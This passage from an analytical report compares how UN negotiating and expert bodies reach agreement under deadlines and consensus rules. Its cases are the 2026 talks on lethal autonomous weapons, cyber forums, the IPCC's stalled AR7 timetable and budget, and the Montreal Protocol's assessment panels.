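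The group did agree to describe the weapons as any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Some members had wanted to go by what a system was designed to do or by its primary function. The chair recorded that the group had considered these proposals and not adopted them, and that what matters is what a system can do. This closes a loophole, since a manufacturer could otherwise claim that a fully autonomous mode was never the product's main purpose.

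EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the wording a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggests parts the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the parts operate together, so sensors and software that might feed into an attack could now count as parts of a weapon. Some states might then have to put them through the legal review they carry out for new weapons. The chair considered the new phrase equivalent to the old one and thought it avoided terms that delegations understood differently. The ambiguity may well have made agreement possible, as ambiguity did for the 2015 cyber group.

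The group still had not finished on Friday 4 September, the last day of its mandate. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at half past seven that evening. Stopping the clock is an old diplomatic fiction in which a meeting runs past its deadline while the official date stays the same. The report's official adoption date is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th.

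Before the break, Turkey stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations, even where it used the word "must". It also repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. The agreement is weaker than the word "consensus" suggests, because some members regard the report as the first draft of a treaty and others do not.

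The group met its deadline, with some help from the stopped clock, and said something new. The United States said an agreed description of these weapons had "long eluded" the group, and cited the paragraphs on control and human judgement as another advance.

Much as in the laboratory results, the agreement came at the last possible moment, and its terms moved towards the states that could most easily do without it. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "to the table" at the last minute. The states that wanted a treaty gave way, probably because letting the mandate expire without a report would have left them with nothing to build on in November. Still, Russia and the United States could have blocked the text at any point in the three years, so the deadline may have affected when they got their cuts more than whether they got them. They also had something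 to lose. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing these weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, and a failure in September would have strengthened the case for discussing them elsewhere.

### What the November conference decided

SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had pointed out that states would have to decide whether to extend, adapt or replace the group when its mandate ended. That decision took up most of the review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026.

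Russia still held that existing international humanitarian law fully covers these weapons, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States wanted the work to continue for several years, with more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. At the conference it favoured voluntary norms, according to the legal news service Jurist.

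Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They argued that existing law was written for human decisions and that ten years of discussion was enough. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that backed them or were open to negotiating. The earlier count of about 70 used a stricter test, readiness to negotiate on a particular draft, so the rise partly reflects a change in the question.

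In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the text through the final days. He criticizes the outcome, but readers can assess the changes in wording without sharing his opinion of them.

| When | What the text would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
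| Friday night | Agree on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Here too, the states that wanted more made the late concessions. The conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

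AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". The group's mandate of December 2021 had also used "elaborate", until the 2023 mandate replaced it with "formulate". Under the 2021 mandate the group was elaborating "possible measures", and it will now be elaborating "an instrument". That is progress, but five years is a long time for a change in wording.

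Thöni considers the decision a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law as saying it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Meanwhile, autonomous weapons were reportedly being used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The group has not yet agreed to anything that requires armies to change what they do.

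The November talks support the complaint that expiring mandates divert effort to deciding what comes next. Russia's procedural objections disrupted the conference from its first day and forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators then spent a night on a handful of words about the next mandate. Still, some of this effort addressed the substance, because the main disagreement about autonomous weapons was whether to negotiate binding rules. Without an expiring mandate, Russia could have avoided answering that question for longer.

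### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

The same convention, with the same consensus rule, has produced a ban quickly before. In October 1995 a review conference in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons after about three weeks of meetings. It prohibits using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. The work took longer than three weeks, because governments and the Red Cross had studied the issue for several years and experts had discussed a draft before the conference. Even so, the convention acted much faster on blinding lasers than it has on autonomous weapons.

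States gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding laser weapons, because hardly any army relied on them. The ban did not cover lasers that armies did use, such as those for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even if they sometimes damage eyes. The United States had opposed a ban but changed its policy a few weeks before states adopted the protocol. A ban on autonomous weapons is much harder to agree on, because several of the states with a veto are building them and expect them to be useful.

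The Vienna conference also had landmines on its agenda, but it failed to reach agreement on them. Armies had millions of mines in stock and considered them useful. The conference had to reconvene in 1996 to agree on new restrictions, which many governments found so weak that they went on to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. The delegates, rules and closing date were the same for both subjects, which makes this close to a controlled comparison. It suggests that a deadline works when the powerful states have little to give up.

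Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, show what states can do when that is not so. In November 2006, another CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiating a treaty about them and settled for more expert discussions. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo, where 46 of them committed in February 2007 to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, ahead of that deadline, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin.

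The Oslo group had a fixed end date, which clearly helped keep the work moving. But its members had also chosen to be there, and they shared the aim of a ban. A state that opposed a ban could not stop the others by staying away.

Talks also continued inside the CCW, where in late 2007 the parties gave their expert group a mandate to "negotiate" a proposal on cluster munitions, the word Russia refused in 2026. They renewed the mandate several times, but in November 2011 a review conference still failed to adopt a protocol. Many states that had joined the ban objected to the draft because it would have allowed weapons that their own treaty prohibited. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may therefore be overestimating what "negotiate" would have given them.

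The outside treaty also had a drawback, because the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022. Singapore made a similar point about autonomous weapons in September, when it argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced systems. The objection is fair, but a treaty can put pressure on states that stay out of it, and a CCW instrument that Russia accepts only because it changes nothing would not be very effective either.

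### A cyber forum with no end date

The UN's new cyber forum, the Global Mechanism, can show what happens without an expiring mandate. In the first four years of each five-year cycle, two thematic groups meet in addition to the yearly plenary, one on specific cyber threats and one on helping countries that lack the means to deal with them. At the review conference in the fifth year, states can change how the Mechanism works, but it continues whether or not they agree. The chair changes every two years.

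It has spent most of its first year on organisation. At a session in March 2026, delegations argued over who should appoint the people who run the thematic groups and who should set those groups' agendas. They were still arguing over the appointments at the first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July, although nobody seems to have objected to the individuals. They adopted the provisional agendas for both the 2026 and 2027 plenaries by consensus. The thematic groups are due to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

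Making the body permanent has so far produced new arguments about procedure, though it was meant to end them. EU Cyber Direct explains this well. A temporary group can tolerate an awkward arrangement because it will expire, but a permanent body's decisions set precedents, so even dull procedural questions matter more. The arguments may subside once the first cycle's practices are in place, and one year is too early to judge.

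The larger worry is that a permanent body lacks the deadline pressure that got the OEWG to agree. In an essay, EU Cyber Direct argues that states converged on common texts because a session was about to close, and doubts that a review conference four years away can do the same. It proposes replacing that pressure with an obligation to show, at regular intervals, what states have put into practice since the last meeting.

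The OEWG's history suggests that the problem may be smaller than this. Three of its four agreed reports came in 2022, 2023 and 2024, when the mandate had at least a year left. The pressure to agree on those reports came from the end of each yearly round of meetings. The Global Mechanism also meets every year, so it can keep that pressure if its members expect each plenary to end with an agreed text. The end of the mandate in 2025 did lead states to decide on a permanent forum, which they could hardly have put off any longer, but it did not settle their disagreements over norms and international law.

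Members of a permanent forum can add a new topic when it comes up, without waiting for the next mandate, which matters a great deal for a fast-moving subject. They can also keep track of what each government promised last time. EU Cyber Direct adds that a standing body can no longer blame a lack of time for a disappointing result. But without a final deadline, its members can keep putting things off until the next year.

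### What more time can settle

The September meeting on autonomous weapons suggests which disagreements are due to a lack of time. The United States said that the group had run out of time on several issues, including when a state should repeat the legal review of a modified weapon. This was probably not just stalling, because France, which was open to a mandate for negotiations, also named the review of modified weapons as unfinished, along with testing standards and limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. These questions are technically difficult. A system that keeps learning after its review may no longer be the system that the lawyers approved, and engineers and lawyers need time to work out when that has happened.

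Longer mandates seem to help with work of this kind. When states renewed the autonomous weapons group's mandate year by year, its main product was a page of principles. With three years and a single draft to revise, the group produced a description of the weapons and several pages on how humans should control them. The comparison is imperfect because the later group also had a more specific task and could build on earlier work. A mandate's length is also a poor guide to how much time a group spends meeting. The three-year mandate included 30 days of formal meetings, only twice as many as the 2013 cyber group needed to reach its agreement on international law.

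More time has done much less to settle whether the rules should be binding. Russia and the United States had heard the arguments for a treaty for more than a decade when they helped remove it from the November text. A third or fourth year of the same mandate would probably not have changed their minds. They might change their minds if their interests changed, for instance if cheap autonomous weapons spread to groups that threaten them, or if the other states seemed likely to write the rules without them.

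Some supporters of a treaty have concluded that extra time mainly helps its opponents. Panama told the September meeting that it would propose cutting the group's meetings to five days if the conference simply repeated the old mandate.

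## What do the IPCC's long cycles gain and cost?

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, has had far more time than any of the weapons or cyber groups. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988 and gave it no end date. It now has 195 member countries, which decide by consensus. Each cycle produces three main reports, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings.

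Every completed cycle has taken longer than the one before. The dates below come from the climate news site Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the current cycle.

| Cycle | Start | Timetable agreed | Three main reports | Synthesis | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Jun 1989 | Jun–Aug 1990 | Aug 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Jun 1993 | Oct–Dec 1995 | Dec 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
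| Third | Sep 1997 | Oct 1998 | Jan–Mar 2001 | Sep 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Nov 2003 | Feb–May 2007 | Nov 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Oct 2009 | Sep 2013–Apr 2014 | Nov 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Sep 2017 | Aug 2021–Apr 2022 | Mar 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | Jul 2023 | Not yet | Undecided | 2029 (planned) | About 6 years |

The pandemic slowed the sixth cycle, which also had more reports to produce than any before it.

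### From outline to approved summary

A cycle starts with scoping, in which experts draft a chapter outline for each report and governments approve it. In the current cycle, governments approved the outlines in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, 19 months after the cycle began. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, says that these outlines refer to equity and justice more than any earlier ones did.

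Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them. For the sixth cycle it chose 721 authors and editors, 44 per cent of them from developing countries and former communist economies, up from 37 per cent in the fifth. For the seventh it chose 664 people, about half of them from those countries. This largely answers the complaint that developing countries made about the early IPCC. But authors can only assess what researchers have published, and most published climate research still comes from rich countries.

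The IPCC does not pay its authors, who write several drafts. Outside experts comment on the first full draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment once more before the final meeting. In the sixth cycle, the physical science report received 78,007 comments, the impacts report 62,418 and the mitigation report 59,212. The authors must respond to every comment, and review editors check that they do.

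Each report also has a cut-off date for the research it can cite. The sixth cycle's physical science report, published in August 2021, could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January that year. The cut-off dates for the other two reports also fell about six months before publication. The synthesis report drew on all three but did not appear until March 2023, more than two years after the cut-off for the physical science.

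Finally, governments meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Any government can object to a sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters, which run to thousands of pages, without debating each line.

### What governments have done with the reports

Governments have a strong record of using the IPCC's main reports. Carbon Brief notes that the fifth assessment has been credited with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming "well below 2C". The agreement also requires a global stocktake every five years, in which countries review their collective progress before setting new national targets. The IPCC (2025) says its sixth synthesis report gave the first stocktake "direct scientific input". The stocktake's final decision, adopted in Dubai in 2023, repeated the assessment's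 finding that greenhouse gas emissions need to fall 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019.

IPCC authors also had some influence themselves. Bill Hare, who heads Climate Analytics, recalls authors and co-chairs sitting in the stocktake's workshops and pushing back when countries made weak arguments. This fits the finding from environmental research that a report's influence comes largely from the process around it. Outside the climate talks, governments use the assessments to write national policy and international courts have quoted them, according to Al-Monitor's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock over key scientific report* (2026).

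It is harder to say how much of this depends on the length of the cycles. The first stocktake also used annual reports from the UN Environment Programme, updates from the International Energy Agency and analysis by the charity Oxfam, which are all much quicker to produce. The IPCC's particular advantage is that so many people check the text and governments approve the summary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* (2025) describes the result as a shared set of facts for governments to base negotiations on. Checking and approving a report takes time, but it does not have to take seven years.

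### The 1.5°C report

The best evidence for this is the IPCC's special report on global warming of 1.5°C. In December 2015, the Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to deliver the report in 2018. The IPCC accepted in April 2016 and approved the summary in October 2018, less than three years after the invitation. The report went through the usual stages and drew 42,001 comments, more than half as many as the much longer physical science report would receive. It came out just under five months after its cut-off date.

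The report found that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. A week after it came out, the British government asked its climate advisers whether the country's target was still adequate. Parliament wrote a target of net zero by 2050 into law the following June. In 2021 the Glasgow climate conference included the 45 per cent figure in its main decision.

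The Paris conference had already agreed on the general idea of balancing emissions and removals, so the report deserves only part of the credit. It still passes the first three tests because the IPCC delivered it on time, it contained something new, and governments took it up. It helped that the question was narrow and that someone outside the IPCC had asked it and set a deadline.

Special reports also add work for many of the people who organise, review and approve the main assessment. The IPCC produced three in the sixth cycle, which contributed to that cycle's length. The seventh has only one, on cities, due in 2027.

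### Ageing evidence and unpaid work

A cut-off six months before publication does little harm to an assessment of the basic physics of warming, because the main conclusions change slowly. The mitigation report is more likely to be out of date, since it covers prices, technologies and policies. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and European governments began rethinking where their energy came from. The mitigation report appeared less than six weeks later, but it could not cover research on the crisis because its cut-off date had been in October 2021.

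Long cycles also demand a lot of authors. The sixth cycle's physical science report had 234 authors and editors, and reviewers sent in more than 330 comments for each of them. Most authors do this work alongside a full-time job. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (2025), one scientist says it is hard to accept a nomination without knowing when the "massive time commitment" will fall. A shorter cycle might not be easier, since authors would have to do much the same work in less time.

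### Does the process make the reports too cautious?

In *Climate Change Prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies that compared projections with later observations. They concluded that the IPCC's physical science reports had underestimated some important changes and that overestimates were less common. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and found more evidence for it than for the alarmism that critics of climate science often allege.

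Sea level is a good example. Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2007 that satellites had measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, whereas the IPCC's central projection had been under 2 millimetres a year. The period was short, so natural variation may explain part of the difference. In the same year, the IPCC's fourth assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded future rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC did not think the published research was sufficient to quantify it. The IPCC said so in the report, but a reader who saw only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

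Brysse and colleagues chose their cases because they were informative, so the cases do not show how often the IPCC is too cautious. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. In its 2007 impacts report, it wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it had to withdraw. Brysse and colleagues attribute much of the IPCC's caution to scientists' own norms, such as restraint and a dislike of sounding emotional. If they are right, other panels could not eliminate such caution just by keeping governments away from the text.

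Governments change the text. At the approval session for the second assessment, in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the statement that humans were affecting the climate. The meeting changed the draft's description of the human influence from "appreciable" to the weaker "discernible", but governments had never before collectively accepted such a finding.

Governments made much larger changes to the fifth assessment's mitigation summary in Berlin in 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that governments had deleted almost 75 per cent of the summary's text on that subject. Delegates had rejected anything that might weaken their position in the climate negotiations, and he suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. Governments also removed figures that grouped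 countries by income and showed how fast emissions were growing in middle-income countries. The deleted material remained in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

Berlin was probably not typical. Mach, Freeman, Mastrandrea and colleagues (2016) compared successive versions of the fifth assessment's summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer, often because governments wanted more detail or a clearer explanation. The two accounts are compatible, because governments seem to cut most when a finding bears directly on who should do what and to ask for additions on most other subjects.

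Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that it commits governments to the findings. A minister who dislikes a conclusion cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists when the ministry's own delegate agreed to the sentence. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, expects that having the new reports and summaries in 2028 would put countries under "much higher pressure" to agree on ambitious messages.

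The limits of this commitment became obvious two months after governments approved the 1.5°C summary. At the December 2018 climate conference in Katowice, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, all IPCC members, would agree only to "note" it. The conference ended up welcoming the report's "timely completion". The four countries were arguing about how warmly to receive the report, but they did not reopen its numbers. Approval seems to settle what the evidence is, at least for a negotiation, without obliging anyone to act on it.

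### Six sessions without a timetable

The main dispute of the seventh cycle is over when governments will approve the reports. The second global stocktake ends at a climate conference in November 2028, and the decision that closed the first invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the second. Some governments want all three main reports by then, while others want at least one later.

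In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, Bomzan (2026) recounts that the IPCC considered the mismatch between its seven-year cycles and the five-yearly stocktakes as early as 2017. It could shorten the cycle to five years, lengthen it to ten with an update halfway, or keep it at seven and write special reports for the stocktakes. The task group that studied these options could not agree on a recommendation.

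In January 2024, in Istanbul, governments agreed that the synthesis report should appear in 2029 but could not agree on dates for the three main reports. They failed again in Sofia that summer and a third time in Hangzhou, though there they approved the reports' outlines. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) calls the approval an important outcome because the IPCC could then start looking for authors.

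At the next session, in Lima in October 2025, the scientists who co-chair the working groups offered a compromise. Their earlier plan had governments approving the reports of the seventh assessment (AR7) in May, June and July 2028. The compromise allowed more time for reviews and moved approval of the impacts and mitigation reports to July and September 2028, but governments did not agree to it either. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* (2025) describes "deepening mistrust" between emerging economies on one side and small islands and developed countries on the other. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, reportedly complained that delegates had been debating pronouns and footnotes while a category five hurricane crossed the Caribbean.

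Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the Bangkok session in March 2026 because he saw no sign that anyone would change position. Saudi Arabia, India, China and others got it added on the first day, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), a report on the session. Some delegates had no instructions on the subject, and several small countries had not attended because they did not expect it to come up. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) counted 106 member countries at the session, just over half the total.

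Delegates spent the rest of the week debating how to prepare a decision for the following session. Some wanted the secretariat to write an options paper, and others wanted a task group of governments. They could not agree on a combination of the two or on a simple postponement. Canada remarked that countries had heard "basically nothing" about the IPCC's scientific work. Delegates also failed to approve the minutes of the previous three sessions.

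At the sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, delegates did at least narrow the choice from several proposals to four, which Bomzan sets out.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

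Options 1 and 4 would deliver everything before the conference in November 2028. Option 3 follows the preferences of Saudi Arabia and India, and option 2 lies in between. The four options are closer together than one might expect after three years of argument. All four would deliver the physical science report by May 2028, and the earliest and latest dates for the mitigation report are ten months apart.

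The meeting ran past its closing time on the Friday, and Skea suspended it. Varadhan (2026) reports in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that many delegations from small islands and the least developed countries had already had to leave.

### The case for 2028

Arguing for 2028, the Netherlands said in Bangkok that delivering reports after the stocktake would "significantly lower the policy relevance of AR7". Countries will use the stocktake to decide on their next climate targets, and the following stocktake is not due until 2033, when the evidence in a report published in 2029 would be getting old. The UN Foundation's *Inside the IPCC* also argues that finishing about two years sooner than usual matters in itself, because little time remains to keep the 1.5°C limit within reach.

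Supporters can also point to the IPCC's rules, under which it should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible. The scientists in charge of the reports recommend 2028. Øvrebø (2026) notes in the Norwegian news report *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* that governments routinely followed such advice in earlier cycles. Hare says that most countries agree with the recommendation, including most of the poorest countries and small islands.

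Even 2028 would be late for the stocktake. Its technical phase, when experts review the evidence, runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science report would arrive in time for this phase. The other two could at best inform the last few months of political negotiation. Goldberg thinks the reports should be available now, or when countries start collecting information, because otherwise some countries will say they had no time to read such large documents.

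### The case for more time

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal supporters of a later date, and China has also argued for one. They argue mainly that the faster plans are unfair. Under those plans, reviews of different reports overlap and approval sessions come close together. A large ministry can give each report to a different team, while a small one may have a single official for all three. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, argues that researchers in developing countries also need time to carry out studies and publish them before the cut-off date. India says its concerns are about these scientists' participation and are not "mechanical or logistical".

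Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC has a broader purpose than informing the stocktake and should not compress its work to meet "external timelines". In Bangkok, it joined India and Russia in asking for a provision in the IPCC's procedures that outside events should not affect when reports appear.

The co-chairs replied that they had overlapped the reviews on purpose, so that experts could read the drafts side by side. Luxembourg argued that the plan was no faster than the fifth cycle, the last one that a pandemic did not disrupt. This is doubtful, because the fifth cycle allowed nearly four years between the choice of authors in June 2010 and the mitigation report in April 2014. In the seventh, the Bureau chose the authors in August 2025, so option 1 would allow just over three years and option 3 nearly four. The supporters of a later date therefore have a good case on pace. But option 1 would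 take about as long from the start of the cycle to the mitigation report as the fourth assessment did, although the authors now have far more research to read.

Many people involved doubt that fairness is the real motive. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* (2025) treats the dispute as a genuine conflict between policy relevance and time for review. But Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia notes that the countries resisting the faster timetable are largely the ones that slow down talks on cutting emissions. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, says that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some comments on inclusivity are legitimate.

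Her view is the most convincing. Saudi Arabia and Russia earn a lot from oil and gas, and a late mitigation report would suit them. Russia also told the Addis Ababa meeting that the risk of outdated literature under option 3 was "minimal", which is hard to reconcile with its concern for quality. Kenya has no comparable interest, and its complaint about cut-off dates describes a real disadvantage. But a few extra months would do little to fix it, since researchers in poor countries mainly lack money and access to journals. Many of the countries with the smallest ministries also want the reports sooner.

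### The budget as a deadline

The scientists had kept working while the IPCC failed six times to agree on a date. About 650 people attended a joint meeting of lead authors in Paris in December 2025, and all three working groups had rough internal drafts by the following March. This is an advantage of a standing body. When the 2017 cyber group failed to agree, it lost its work on every other subject as well.

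They could do so because governments approved the money one year at a time. In Lima, for instance, the IPCC (2025) announced a budget for 2026 even though the timetable talks had failed. Skea explained that this worked as long as the rival timetables called for the same meetings, but that they would diverge during 2027. A 2027 budget that paid for a particular authors' meeting would therefore favour one timetable. The IPCC's minutes (2026) record that two co-chairs were already asking for reassurance that they could plan a meeting for early 2027.

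In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia had warned that putting off the timetable might mean no budget, and the Addis Ababa meeting ended without one. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting describes a "serious funding crisis". This added to an existing crisis, since the IPCC had been spending more than it received for several years. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it has, whether on its daily work or on meetings of authors.

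Governments met again online from 1 December and reached a deal early on 4 December, less than four weeks before the money would have stopped. The IPCC said in a press release that the agreement on a 2027 budget would let it "continue its work on all planned products". Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the release "misleading" and said the work could continue, "but under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session explains that the budget is only partial, and quotes Skea calling it a "severe compromise".

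The online format also caused a fairness problem. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to take part. This supports the argument that poorer countries struggle to keep up with the IPCC's work. It is also a reason to settle the timetable, since extra sessions take up these countries' time and money.

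The December deal resembles September's deal on autonomous weapons. In both cases a deadline forced governments to agree, but only on what was about to expire. They deferred the timetable to their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027.

### Who controls the calendar?

That deferral may have decided the matter. Skea had said that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Nobody has formally withdrawn options 1 and 4, but each failed session has made them harder to carry out. At Addis Ababa, India pointed out that, according to the chair's own paper, it was no longer feasible to publish all three reports before June 2028, as some countries had once asked. Because decisions require consensus, governments that want a later date can get one by prolonging the argument.

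The IPCC is exposed to this because the governments that its findings will put under pressure also set its calendar. Other bodies have less room for such disputes. The ozone treaty requires an assessment at least every four years, and the General Assembly told the UN's AI panel to report annually. An expert group with a fixed mandate gets its date from whoever created it. Its members can still miss that date, as several groups did, but they cannot spend three years deciding on it.

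An outside request is not always enough to change the IPCC's plans. The same climate conference that had asked for the 1.5°C report later invited the IPCC to align its reports with the stocktake, and the IPCC was free to decline both requests. It agreed to the 1.5°C report within months, in 2016. That request was easier to accept because it added a report without moving the existing ones, and because governments had just adopted the Paris Agreement. The current invitation affects the timing of the main reports, and Skea says groups of countries have now lost trust in one another.

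If the impacts and mitigation reports come too late, governments will have to bring other evidence to the stocktake. De Pryck expects them to use the kinds of reports they submitted last time, and Yao suggests that the special report on cities could partly stand in for the mitigation report. Hare is more worried. No other source has the IPCC's formal standing in the climate talks, and he thinks the gap would leave room for "so-called science".

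## How does membership affect what a group can say?

A few governments have prevented the IPCC from agreeing on its timetable for almost three years, because any of its 195 members can withhold consensus. This suggests keeping groups small, and a simple model supports that. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of blocking the final text, the chance of agreement is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of members, so it falls as the group grows.

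| Members | Chance that nobody blocks |
|---|---|
| 15 | 74% |
| 25 | 60% |
| 193 | 2% |

The model fits small groups quite well. The six cyber GGEs had between 15 and 25 members, and four of them (67 per cent) agreed. It does not fit large groups at all. Both cyber OEWGs were open to all 193 UN members and both agreed, an outcome with odds of about 1 in 2,400 under the model.

### Why 193 states can agree

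Governments do not decide independently. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows the European Union's delegate speaking for 37 states at the cyber forum's July 2026 session. A small country with no strong interest in a paragraph will usually go along with its allies, so giving it a seat adds little risk of a veto.

The states most likely to object also tend to be members whatever the size of the group. Just Security's *The UN Cyber Groups, GGE and OEWG* points out that the GGEs always included the five permanent members of the Security Council. Suppose that only those five ever block, each with a probability of 6 per cent. The chance of agreement is then 73 per cent whether the group has 15 members or 193. This model is also too simple, since Cuba was among the objectors in 2017, but it fits the record far better.

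In practice, negotiators cut or soften a passage until the objectors can accept it. According to Digital Watch, the second cyber OEWG's final report lost a voluntary checklist for implementing the norms, though many delegations had wanted it. The report also lost its dedicated sections on international law. The Arab Group complained about that cut but still joined the consensus.

Just Security found signs of the same thing in the wording of the two 2021 reports. The word "should" appears 23 times in the OEWG's report and 37 times in the GGE's. "Must" appears only in the GGE's, three times, each time repeating something that states had accepted years earlier. Michele Markoff, the American expert, said in 2017 that she wanted "clear and direct statements" on how international law applies. In 2021 she praised her colleagues for their willingness to bridge differences. The article concludes that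 reaching consensus had become a goal of its own.

A veto therefore mostly affects what a group says, and much less whether it reports. Even the effect of size on what a group says may be small. Just Security judges that neither 2021 group achieved more than the other, because the same major powers sat in both. The GGE named international humanitarian law and the OEWG would not, but the article regards this difference as minuscule.

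### How little eight groups can prove

Both OEWGs agreed and two of the six GGEs did not, but this is too little evidence to conclude that the open format works better. If the two failures had fallen at random among the eight groups, there would still be about a 54 per cent chance that both OEWGs succeeded, because 15 of the 28 possible pairs of groups consist of two GGEs.

Stronger evidence that open groups succeed more often than GGEs would take decades to collect. If an OEWG has the same two-in-three chance of success as a GGE, the odds of an unbroken run of successes fall below 5 per cent only after eight mandates, or 40 years at five years each. If the failed working group on space threats is also counted, open groups have succeeded two times out of three, the same rate as the cyber GGEs. Format may still matter, but there are too few cases to tell.

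### Delegates and experts

Whether members speak for their governments matters more than the size of the group. A delegate who objects to a sentence in a GGE can stop the whole report. The technology panel of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, also works by consensus, but UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* require its reports to reflect minority views. If one expert disagrees, the report goes ahead with a paragraph on the dissenting view.

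Members of the panel may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups, and nobody who currently represents a country under the treaty may serve. But governments nominate every member of the main panel and jointly appoint them for renewable terms of up to four years. Bella Maranion, a co-chair listed in UNEP's *TEAP Members*, has declared that she works full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency, where she supports the American transition away from ozone-depleting substances. She presumably knows what her employer would like the panel to find, but the rules bar the agency from telling her what to sign, and her objection alone would not block the report.

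### The ozone treaty's engineers

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Three standing panels supply the evidence for the treaty's regular reviews of its controls. One covers the state of the ozone layer, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), looks at whether industry can do without a given chemical and at what cost.

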